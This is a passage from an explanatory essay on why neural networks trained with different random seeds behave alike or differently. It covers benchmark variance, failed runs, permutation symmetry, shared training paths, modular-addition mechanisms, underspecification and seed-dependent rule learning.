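Nobody has trained a large language model thousands of times, so the evidence on language models comes from much smaller sets of runs. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Here are their results on six of the tests:

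| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | 95% margin of error for one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.99 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
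| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.98 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 8.30 |

The standard deviations are averages over 21 checkpoints during training. The last column instead shows how far a model's score might move if the test had other questions of the same kind. When researchers compare two models on the same questions, the variation between seeds is more relevant. On ARC-Challenge, for example, two single runs would have to differ by about 2.2 points before researchers could be fairly confident that their recipes differ.

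These figures don't separate luck from quality as Jordan's estimate does, but they suggest that the models share many of their mistakes. PIQA has two answers per question, so we can apply the error/(2n) formula. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.79 points, almost twice the measured 0.41. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but the gap is probably because these models make the same errors more often than calibrated runs would. We also have less reason to expect calibration here, since the models were not trained on questions like those in the test.

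The test format also affects the scores and how much they vary. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models averaged 25.9% when they had to pick a letter from A to D. That is close to guessing, and the standard deviation was 0.57 points. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer, the average rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points.

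Some smaller models vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, even when all runs saw the data in the same order. HellaSwag scores and the models' general ability to predict text were relatively stable, as one would expect from the 7-billion-weight models. Part of the difference may arise because some tests are so hard for small models that many of their answers are close to guesses. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations and found little difference between seeds in most cases. The larger differences tended to be on phenomena where accuracy was low.

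A stable average can also hide unstable results on a single test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied whether a short first stage of training on artificial data helps. A model with 3 billion weights, trained with three seeds, averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a range of tasks, but its scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The estimated benefit of the first stage on that test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have led researchers to conclude either that it helped or that it hurt.

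### Individual predictions of language models

The PolyPythias runs allow a closer comparison because van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints from throughout training. The models have between 14 million and 410 million weights, and each seed changed the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. The final kappa was about 0.5, which means two runs would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions on a test with four equally common answers.

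Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The researchers suspect that the models agreed early on because they all fell back on the same wrong answers, not because they understood the tasks. The models' internal representations developed more consistently. At each stage of training, simple classifiers could extract similar amounts of grammatical and other linguistic information from them, whatever the seed.

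Fehlauer and colleagues followed the next-token probabilities of the same models and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models hardly change. They give every token roughly the same probability, so they are fairly similar.
2. From step 16 to 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is. They still mostly ignore the context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they start to use the context, and their predictions quickly move apart.
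4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. This phase begins at about the time they develop induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow.

In the fourth phase, runs of larger models grew alike faster, while runs of the smallest models hardly did so at all and ended about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size before it can learn stable predictions. If the trend continues, separate runs of today's much larger models should give more similar predictions, but the largest model in the study had only 410 million weights. The similarity measured at that size may also be too low, because one of the five runs was an outlier with a sudden jump in its loss.

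After training, the models' predictions were largely similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but less so for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, their predictions differed more than they had before training. Untrained models all give every token about the same probability, whereas trained models differ in when they predict a rare word is likely to appear.

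Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a grammar test, and the last two phases also appeared in a set of BERT models. Their main measurements cover only 4,662 tokens of English text. The learning rate was also changing during the early phases, which may have affected when the models diverged.

The remaining differences between seeds, around 0.1 bits per byte, are modest on the scale that Kishino and colleagues worked out. In other, widely used models, fine-tuning changed predictions by a median of 0.40 bits per byte, and rounding a model's weights to 8 bits changed them by 0.44. A new seed therefore seems to change a language model's average predictions less than some routine engineering steps do.

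### Runs that fail

Most of these comparisons concern runs that went well, but sometimes the same recipe fails with a particular seed. The two outlying PolyPythias runs were both among the ten with 410 million weights. Their loss jumped during training, and their accuracy dropped. Statistics of their weights, such as the average size and variance, began to differ from those of the other runs long before the accuracy did. But van der Wal and colleagues could predict how well a run would end from such statistics only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computing time.

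In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), three of eight training runs failed. All eight used the design of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with an ordinary recipe, and differed only in their starting weights and data order. Oskin judged them by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Five runs ended between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The early layers of the failed networks also produced representations that were less than half as varied by Oskin's measure. Eight runs are too few to show how often this recipe fails, since three failures out of eight are consistent with any true failure rate from about 9% to 76%.

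Faulty data can make a training recipe fail under some seeds but not others. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, added random tokens to the training text of models with between 480 million and 5.2 billion weights. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 steps. With 15% random tokens, two of four example runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model diverged, though the runs differed only in seed.

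Researchers trained 20 seeds for each setting to estimate how often runs diverge. Larger models diverged more often, and adding layers increased the rate more than widening them. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were random. On clean text, none of the 20 runs at each size diverged, but 20 runs without a divergence would not be surprising even if the true rate were one in ten.

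Researchers often leave failed runs out when they compare networks. Kishino and colleagues excluded the two PolyPythias outliers, and Oskin excluded his three failed runs from the main analysis. This makes sense for measuring how alike successful networks are, but it understates how much results vary between runs of the same training recipe. The standard deviation of perplexity is about 0.27 across Oskin's five successful runs and about 7 across all eight.

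## Why do networks with different weights behave so alike?

Networks trained with the same recipe behave alike mainly because they learn from the same data, and because training favours some of the functions that fit those data over others. Researchers have also suggested that the finished networks are nearly the same network with its neurons in a different order, that low-loss paths join all good solutions, and that networks develop the same internal representations. Some evidence supports each of these ideas, but none of them alone explains why separate runs give similar answers.

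### The same network in a different order?

As in the toy network with two hidden neurons, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Three neurons have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, each layer can be reordered independently, so 6 × 6 = 36 different lists of weights compute the same function. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a simple network with three layers of 512 neurons, and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50.

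To reorder layer ℓ, one rearranges its incoming weights W and its constant terms b with a matrix P, then rearranges the next layer's weights to match:

W′ₗ = P Wₗ
b′ₗ = P bₗ
W′ₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁ Pᵀ

Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the change in the next layer cancels the change in layer ℓ.

Only the seed determines which of these equivalent versions a run ends in. So perhaps separate runs find much the same solution, but with the neurons in a different order. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for most networks found by ordinary training, the neurons can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two of these networks.

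Nobody can try 10³⁴⁹⁸ orders, so Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to search for a good one:

- Run the same examples through both networks and pair up neurons that respond alike. A computer can find the best pairing for each layer efficiently.
- Pair up neurons with similar weights. This is harder, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. The method improves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes, which usually takes between seconds and a few minutes.
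- Search for the order that gives the halfway blend of the two networks the lowest loss. This worked best but took far more computation.

Matching greatly reduced the barriers between separately trained networks. For two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared. On ImageNet, some of the barrier remained, though the researchers suspect that wider networks would reduce it further.

These results are weaker than the full conjecture because, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out, they concern only pairs of networks. If we reorder networks B and C so that each matches A, there may still be a barrier between B and C. For all the networks to share one basin, each would need a single order that works with all the others. The paper found that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, so a shared basin may be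 possible for very wide networks.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training would not find these solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture. But they show that the architecture alone does not guarantee a single basin, so the training process must somehow favour solutions that match.

### Copies that start identical

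The main evidence against reordering as a full explanation comes from Kwok and colleagues, who slightly perturbed one of two identical copies of a network. If the copies had ended up as reordered versions of each other, matching their neurons should have removed the barrier between them. They tried matching neurons by weights and by activity, and neither method lowered the barriers.

A better order may exist that the methods failed to find. Kwok and colleagues think this is unlikely, because matching by weights lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks that started from different random weights, even where methods that need more compute do better. Matching by weights didn't help at all for copies that started identical. The copies' internal representations, as measured by CKA, also differed more when the barrier was higher, and reordering cannot cause such a difference.

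The copies still reached similar accuracy, so two networks can perform equally well without being reordered versions of each other, at least as far as current matching methods can detect. Even a successful match would not show that two networks give the same answers, since networks with no barrier between them can disagree on many photographs.

### Curved paths between solutions

Even when a loss barrier lies on the straight line between two networks, a curved path may avoid it. Kwok and colleagues cite several theoretical and experimental studies, including Draxler et al. (2018) and Garipov et al. (2018), which suggest that curved low-loss paths may connect most or all good solutions.

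Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ returns its input unchanged whenever w₁w₂ = 1, so (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both perfect solutions. Averaging them gives (5.05, 5.05), which multiplies the input by about 25.5 and has a loss of about 300. But along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that connects the two solutions, the loss stays at zero and the function never changes.

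No such path joins (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because w₁ would have to pass through zero, where the loss is 0.5. With more neurons, reordering them can make a path possible. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for networks without activation functions whose layers are invertible matrices. Their perfect solutions can form separate pieces, but if each layer has at least two neurons, a suitable reordering moves a solution from one piece to another, so all perfect solutions are connected up to reordering.

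However, a low-loss path shows only that every network along it does well on the examples used to measure the loss. Suppose a model has two inputs and calculates ax₁ + bx₂. The correct answer is always x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example. A model with a = 1 and b = −5 and a model with a = 1 and b = 5 both fit the training data perfectly, and every model on the straight line between them also has zero loss. But when both inputs are 1, the first model gives −4 and the second gives 6.

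Curved paths therefore can't explain why networks behave alike, but they help explain why training often succeeds from different starting points. Good solutions seem to form large connected regions instead of isolated minima.

### One path through the space of predictions

In the example with two inputs, the data determine a but not b. Where data are plentiful, they leave less undetermined, so networks that fit them have to give similar answers on inputs similar to those data.

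Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks by their predictions throughout training rather than by their weights. They trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, augmentation and seed. They took about 70 checkpoints from each run, for a total of 151,407 models. They described each model by the probabilities it gave to the ten categories on all 50,000 training photographs. Because the ten probabilities for a photograph add up to 1, only nine are independent, so each model is a point in a space with 9 × 50,000 = 450,000 dimensions.

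The distance between two models p and q was

d(p, q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ꜀ √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) )

where n runs over the N photographs and c over the categories. The distance is zero if the models give identical probabilities. If one always gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other gives 60% and 40%, it is about 0.07.

The researchers then looked for a small number of dimensions that would preserve these distances. By their measure, three dimensions captured 76% of the structure and 50 captured 98%. So the models stayed close to a thin, curved sheet, although they could have spread over a vast space.

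Architecture had the largest effect on a run's path, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Runs that differed only in their starting weights followed very similar paths. A large ResNet took much the same path as a small one, but faster. Networks first trained on random labels began in a very different part of the space, but they soon joined the usual path when trained on the correct labels.

The weights showed no such pattern. Even for a single recipe, each run from new starting weights added directions of its own instead of staying within a few shared ones.

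Some of the similarity in predictions is unavoidable, because every network starts by giving all categories roughly equal probabilities and every successful one ends close to the correct answers on the training photographs. Runs could still take very different routes between those two points. Mao and colleagues suggest that the routes are alike because networks learn the same easy photographs first and the same hard ones last.

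Networks are less tightly constrained on new photographs, where three dimensions captured 63% of the structure and networks with different architectures ended further apart. Networks with the same architecture still tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. This is consistent with the disagreement between seeds that Jordan and others measured, because a map that preserves the large distances among 150,000 models can easily hide the small distances between two finished runs.

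Researchers are still working out why the paths are so similar. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) studies linear models, which are easier to analyse, and argues that the similarity comes from the task rather than from any lack of flexibility in the networks. Mao and colleagues suggest that both the structure of typical data and the common starting point contribute. In their tests on artificial data, ten dimensions captured 87% of the structure when runs started near equal probabilities and 85% when they started from ten different places, so the common start seems to be only part of the explanation.

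### How long do the starting weights matter?

When the training data don't determine which function a network learns, the training recipe still can. In the example with two inputs, plain gradient descent never changes b, because b has no effect on the training loss, so two runs that start with different values of b learn different functions. But many recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. b then approaches zero from any starting value, and the two runs learn almost the same function.

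Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how strongly starting weights affect real networks. They trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the random starting weights in 25 steps, from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds at each scale. They define initialization memory as the gap between the best and the worst scale:

memory = max over σ of A(σ) − min over σ of A(σ)

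Here σ is the scale and A(σ) is the average test accuracy of the ten seeds. They repeated this for five optimizers and five batch sizes, and then tried other settings:

| Recipe | Batch size | Initialization memory (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 128 | 26.5 |
| Same, 5,000 epochs | 128 | about 26 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 128 | 4.3 |
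| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 16 | 22.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 16 | 1.6 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 16 or 128 | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned recipe: learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay, augmentation | 128 | 0.0 |

In the first row, networks at every scale reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training photographs, but test accuracy fell from about 85% at the smallest scale to about 59% at the largest. Fitting the same data was therefore not enough to make the networks behave alike. The well-tuned recipe removed the effect of scale and gave the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

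How much of the starting weights' effect remains depends on the product of the weight decay strength λ, the learning rate η and the number of steps K, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide. The example's weight b keeps about e^(−ληK) of its starting value after K steps. Das and colleagues calculated ληK for gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. With weaker weight decay, ληK was 0.94, which would leave 39% of b's starting value, and the measured memory was 17.4 points. With weight decay five times as strong, ληK was 4.7, which would leave 0.9%, and the memory fell below 1 point.

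They propose similar quantities for other ways training erases the starting scale. The quantity is η²K/B for the noise from small batches, where B is the batch size, and ηK for optimizers like Adam. These formulas explain why training at a low learning rate for 5,000 epochs hardly helped, because η² was so small that η²K/B stayed small even after that many steps. The researchers derived the formulas from simple models and don't claim to have proved them for real networks.

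The study varied the scale of the starting weights, which normally stays the same from seed to seed. A memory of zero means that average accuracy no longer depends on that scale, but two seeds can still give different answers. Jordan's well-trained networks differed on individual photographs even though their true accuracy was almost identical. So ordinary training recipes seem to erase the broad effects of the starting weights but not all of the details.

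### Do networks learn the same representations?

Networks may also behave alike because they come to represent their inputs in the same way. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared separately trained image classifiers and found that they reliably learned some features but not others. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because all the data reflect the same world.

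If data about the same world are enough to produce similar representations, models with the same data and architecture should have very similar ones. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *All Roads Lead to Rome?* on 25 BERT models that differed only in their seeds. For a pair of models, they trained a third network to convert one model's representation of a sentence into the other's. The conversion had to be reversible, so it could not discard any information. Early layers were generally more alike across seeds than later ones. The attention weights, which determine how strongly the model relates each word to the others, were more alike than the representations.

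This method may make representations look more alike than they are. A reversible conversion can stretch and bend a representation greatly, so a good fit shows that two models hold similar information, but not that they organize it the same way. In a test on artificial data, the method recovered a known conversion with an error of 0.006, compared with 0.14 to 1.09 for simpler methods. But the researchers had created the data with the same kind of conversion the method is designed to find, which gave it an advantage.

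BERT is also small by current standards, so these results can't settle the Platonic hypothesis, which is about what happens as models improve. Even if the hypothesis is right, shared representations would be more a result of learning from similar data than a separate explanation for similar behaviour.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks with similar outputs may work differently inside. The best-known example is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this on a dial with p = 59 numbers and described two methods, both perfectly accurate.

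In both methods, the network places the numbers around a circle, with number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. The "clock" method adds the two angles. On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network gives each possible answer c the score

cos( w(a + b − c) )

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

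The "pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is at 15°. For 0 and 1 it is also at 15°, but further from the centre, and for 6 and 7 it is on the opposite side, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, like slices of a pizza, and the network only has to work out which pair contains the midpoint. The score is now

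|cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is at the centre and can't be used to work out the answer. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. A clock network with three circles was still 100% accurate.

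The extra factor also lets us tell the methods apart. The score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle in a pizza network, but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means the score depends only on the distance and 1 means the distance doesn't matter. The value was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

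The clock method requires multiplying the inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can calculate easily. When the researchers gradually replaced learned attention with a constant, networks switched quite sharply from clock to pizza. Wider networks switched while more of the learned attention remained. So the difference came largely from the architecture, although the paper reports that the starting weights can also affect which method a network learns.

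Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% of the four-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circular arrangement as a robust pattern across studies of modular addition.

Two later papers question whether the clock and the pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both follow one general strategy. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number that fits all the sets. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Networks do something similar with sets that have less exact boundaries. McCracken and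 colleagues accept that the detailed calculations can be very different.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of newly trained networks, as well as the clock and pizza models that Zhong's team had published. In both published models, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the disc that the pizza method predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice. They found a torus (the surface of a ring) in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. They regard the disc as a flattened torus, and therefore count both as the same family of solutions.

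Whether two of these networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how detailed the description of the method is. Both kinds of network get every sum right, so their answers can't show whether their methods differ. Both teams had to study the scores and the activity inside the networks to find a difference.

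## When does a tiny difference change what a network does?

A tiny difference can change what a network does when training allows more than one behaviour. Several rules may fit the training data, or chance may determine which of two competing solutions the network learns. In reinforcement learning, a small difference may also change the data the network learns from next. Even when average behaviour stays the same, behaviour on individual cases can differ.

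Most of the evidence comes from comparing runs with different seeds, which differ by far more than one bit. The results probably apply to tiny differences too, because Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change often has nearly the same effect as a new seed. One study of how language models refuse requests tested this more directly by repeating a pretraining run from the same seed.

### When the training data fit more than one rule

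In the earlier example with two inputs, x₂ was zero in all the training data, so two models that fit the data perfectly could give −4 and 6 for the same new input. Real data rarely constrain a model so little, but they often contain a shortcut that works nearly as well as the proper rule.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same pretrained weights and the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. The 6.9% disagreement rate was less than half of each model's error rate, so the models shared more of their mistakes than separately trained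 image classifiers usually do.

The models differed far more on a second test, which checks whether a model uses grammar or only looks for shared words. For example, "the nurse called the pilot" does not imply "the pilot called the nurse", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%; guessing would give 50%. The test has six main categories, and the models scored reasonably alike in five of them. In the sixth, where looking for shared words gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many low points, and that a network with few built-in assumptions about language is equally likely to settle in any of them.

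D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Developers can't tell these networks apart by ordinary testing, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one they get.

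Underspecification makes runs fail in different ways, whereas a flaw in the data that affects every run should make them all fail in the same way. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and a network can learn to look for the ink. If the ink improves predictions on the training data, every run should learn to use it and then make the same kind of errors on unmarked skin.

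To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took a larger network called BiT, pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times. They tested all the networks on corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings:

| Test photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy (%) | ResNet-50: standard deviation (points) | BiT: average accuracy (%) | BiT: standard deviation (points) |
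|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy on pixelated photographs varied far more than chance can explain. With 50,000 photographs, the standard deviation would be at most 0.18 points if the networks were equally good and their errors independent, but it was 2.4. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Jordan found a similar but smaller increase in spread when he tested ImageNet networks on drawings.

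Average accuracy on ObjectNet varied little between seeds, but two ResNet-50 networks trained with different seeds gave different answers on 50.9% of its photographs. They disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects.

The researchers found similar problems in medical classifiers. Ten networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more from network to network on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten networks trained to classify skin conditions varied more in accuracy on one skin type than chance would easily explain, but the researchers call that result exploratory.

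### Different rules in different basins

If two models have learned different rules, there may be a loss barrier between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), using the BERT models from McCoy's experiment. They took the five models that did best on the shared-words test and the five that did worst, then blended the weights of pairs of models. Barriers were low within each group and high between groups. They measured the barriers on ordinary test questions, which models in both groups answer well.

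They then sorted the models into two clusters using only the barriers between them, taking the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. A model's cluster was a good predictor of whether it relied on shared words. The same method worked for BERT models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. How sharply the loss curved around a model was a much worse predictor of the rule it had learned.

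Neither basin contained models that fully understood grammar. Models in the larger basin mostly avoided the shared-words shortcut but tended to use another, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. That assumption fails for "If the guest left, the host slept," which does not imply that the guest left. Models in the two basins also scored somewhat differently on ordinary questions, not only on unfamiliar ones.

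Longer training would probably not have made all the runs agree. In the experiment with pairs of questions, some models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one as training went on, but models near the centre of the smaller cluster became more separated from the larger one. Juneja and colleagues therefore suggest that barriers early in fine-tuning could be used to predict which rule a model will end up with.

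This makes barriers more informative here than in the image experiments, where two networks could share a basin and still disagree on many photographs. A barrier seems to be better evidence of the general rule a network follows than of its answers to individual borderline cases.

### Newer and larger models

More recent work has found underspecification in much larger models. The speech recognizers in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* all started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the data order and dropout. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on volunteers' recordings. On another collection of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the system served worst, differed by up to 4.68 percentage points across six seeds. Across three seeds of a model with 8 billion weights, error rates differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points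 on volunteers' recordings.

More training data reduced the differences between seeds only when the data were also more varied. Increasing the clean speech from 100 to 460 hours made networks trained with different seeds differ more in how unequally they treated the groups. Adding 500 hours of more difficult speech made them differ less on most measures. This would make sense if more recordings of the same kind don't determine how a network handles unfamiliar speech. But changing the variety while keeping the amount constant had an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

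The three 35-billion-weight models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* all kept to Greek, but the share of their responses missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

Ordinary training may also fail to determine how robust a network is. A network is certifiably robust on an input if one can prove that no change to the input below a given size will alter its answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared how robust the same networks were on two test sets. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the correlation was at least 96.6%, so some seeds did produce more robust networks. For classifiers trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, and a seed that looked robust on one test set was often no better than others on the second.

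### When chance picks one of two solutions

Sometimes underspecification leads nearly every run to follow one of two rules, instead of producing a continuous range of outcomes. The seed determines which rule a run follows. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "the dog can swim" into "can the dog swim?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb (such as "can" or "does") or the auxiliary verb of the main clause.

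Both rules work for simple sentences, but they produce different questions from "the dog that can swim does bark." The first rule gives "can the dog that swim does bark?" and the second, which is correct in English, gives "does the dog that can swim bark?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. On test sentences where the rules differ, a network scores 0% if it always follows the first rule and 100% if it always follows the second.

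Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds for each setting. In one setting, mean accuracy was 68.8%, but the runs were clustered near 0% and 100%. If every run had scored exactly 0% or 100%, this mean would correspond to 55 correct runs and 25 incorrect ones:

(55 × 100% + 25 × 0%) / 80 = 68.75%

No run would then be within 31 points of the mean, and the standard deviation would be about 46 points. Someone who read only the mean would expect a network that gets about two thirds of the questions right, but training would almost never produce one. A few extra seeds might not reveal the problem, because the chance that three runs would all learn the same rule is 0.6875³ + 0.3125³, or about 36%.

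Smaller, three-layer networks, however, scored around 70% with most seeds because they didn't apply either rule consistently. Six-layer networks usually followed one rule throughout. A larger network can therefore apply a rule more consistently within each run, even though its behavior varies more between runs.

More runs learned the correct rule when more training sentences had a structure that favoured it. But even when all the sentences that could influence the choice favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one. The researchers suspect that those sentences were not diverse enough.

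The researchers also found two clusters when they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test examples had 40. At many sizes, some networks handled the longer numbers well while others mostly failed.

Such clusters could help explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and a larger model size raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The mean score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trained one model of each size could easily mistake this gradual change in probability for a sudden breakthrough.

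Exact scoring can also create sudden jumps because it gives no credit for nearly right answers, but the clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the test questions instead. The runs' losses on the language model's ordinary training text, in contrast, formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. A developer who watched only that loss could not have told that the runs had learned different rules.

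To test a real language model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, with random weights. They then continued training it on news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

- When 5% of the data were questions, most runs scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the right format.
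- At 10%, some runs still scored near 0%, while others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing among four options.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%.

A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format in every run when the share of questions was 10%, but showed the same split when the share was much lower. So in this case, the larger model needed less data to learn the format reliably. However, replacing two layers is a much larger disturbance than changing a seed at the start of ordinary pretraining, and the random layers may have made failure more common.

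A tiny difference could decide which of two solutions a run reaches if the run starts close to a ridge, as in the small w₁w₂ network. This changes what the network does only if the two solutions give different answers to some inputs. The clock and pizza methods of modular addition, for example, give the same answers. Zhao's experiments don't show how many runs start close enough to such a ridge for one bit to matter.

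### When the network's outputs affect its training data

In most of the training described so far, a network's mistakes don't change which examples come next. In reinforcement learning, however, the network tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. So once two runs start to act differently, they also learn from different experiences.

Suppose a model can solve a problem by method A or method B and chooses A with probability p. Write z for ln(p/(1 − p)), which rises as A becomes more likely. If the methods earn average rewards r_A and r_B, gradient steps that increase the expected reward change z by

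zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η pₜ(1 − pₜ)(r_A − r_B)

If A is better, p increases, but slowly while the model rarely tries A, because the factor p(1 − p) is only 0.0099 when p is 1%, compared with 0.25 when p is 50%. p increases about twice as fast in a run that starts at 2% as in one that starts at 1%, so a small initial difference grows. With enough training, both runs should still end up using A, but they may differ greatly if training ends early. If the two rewards are equal, nothing in this equation makes the runs converge.

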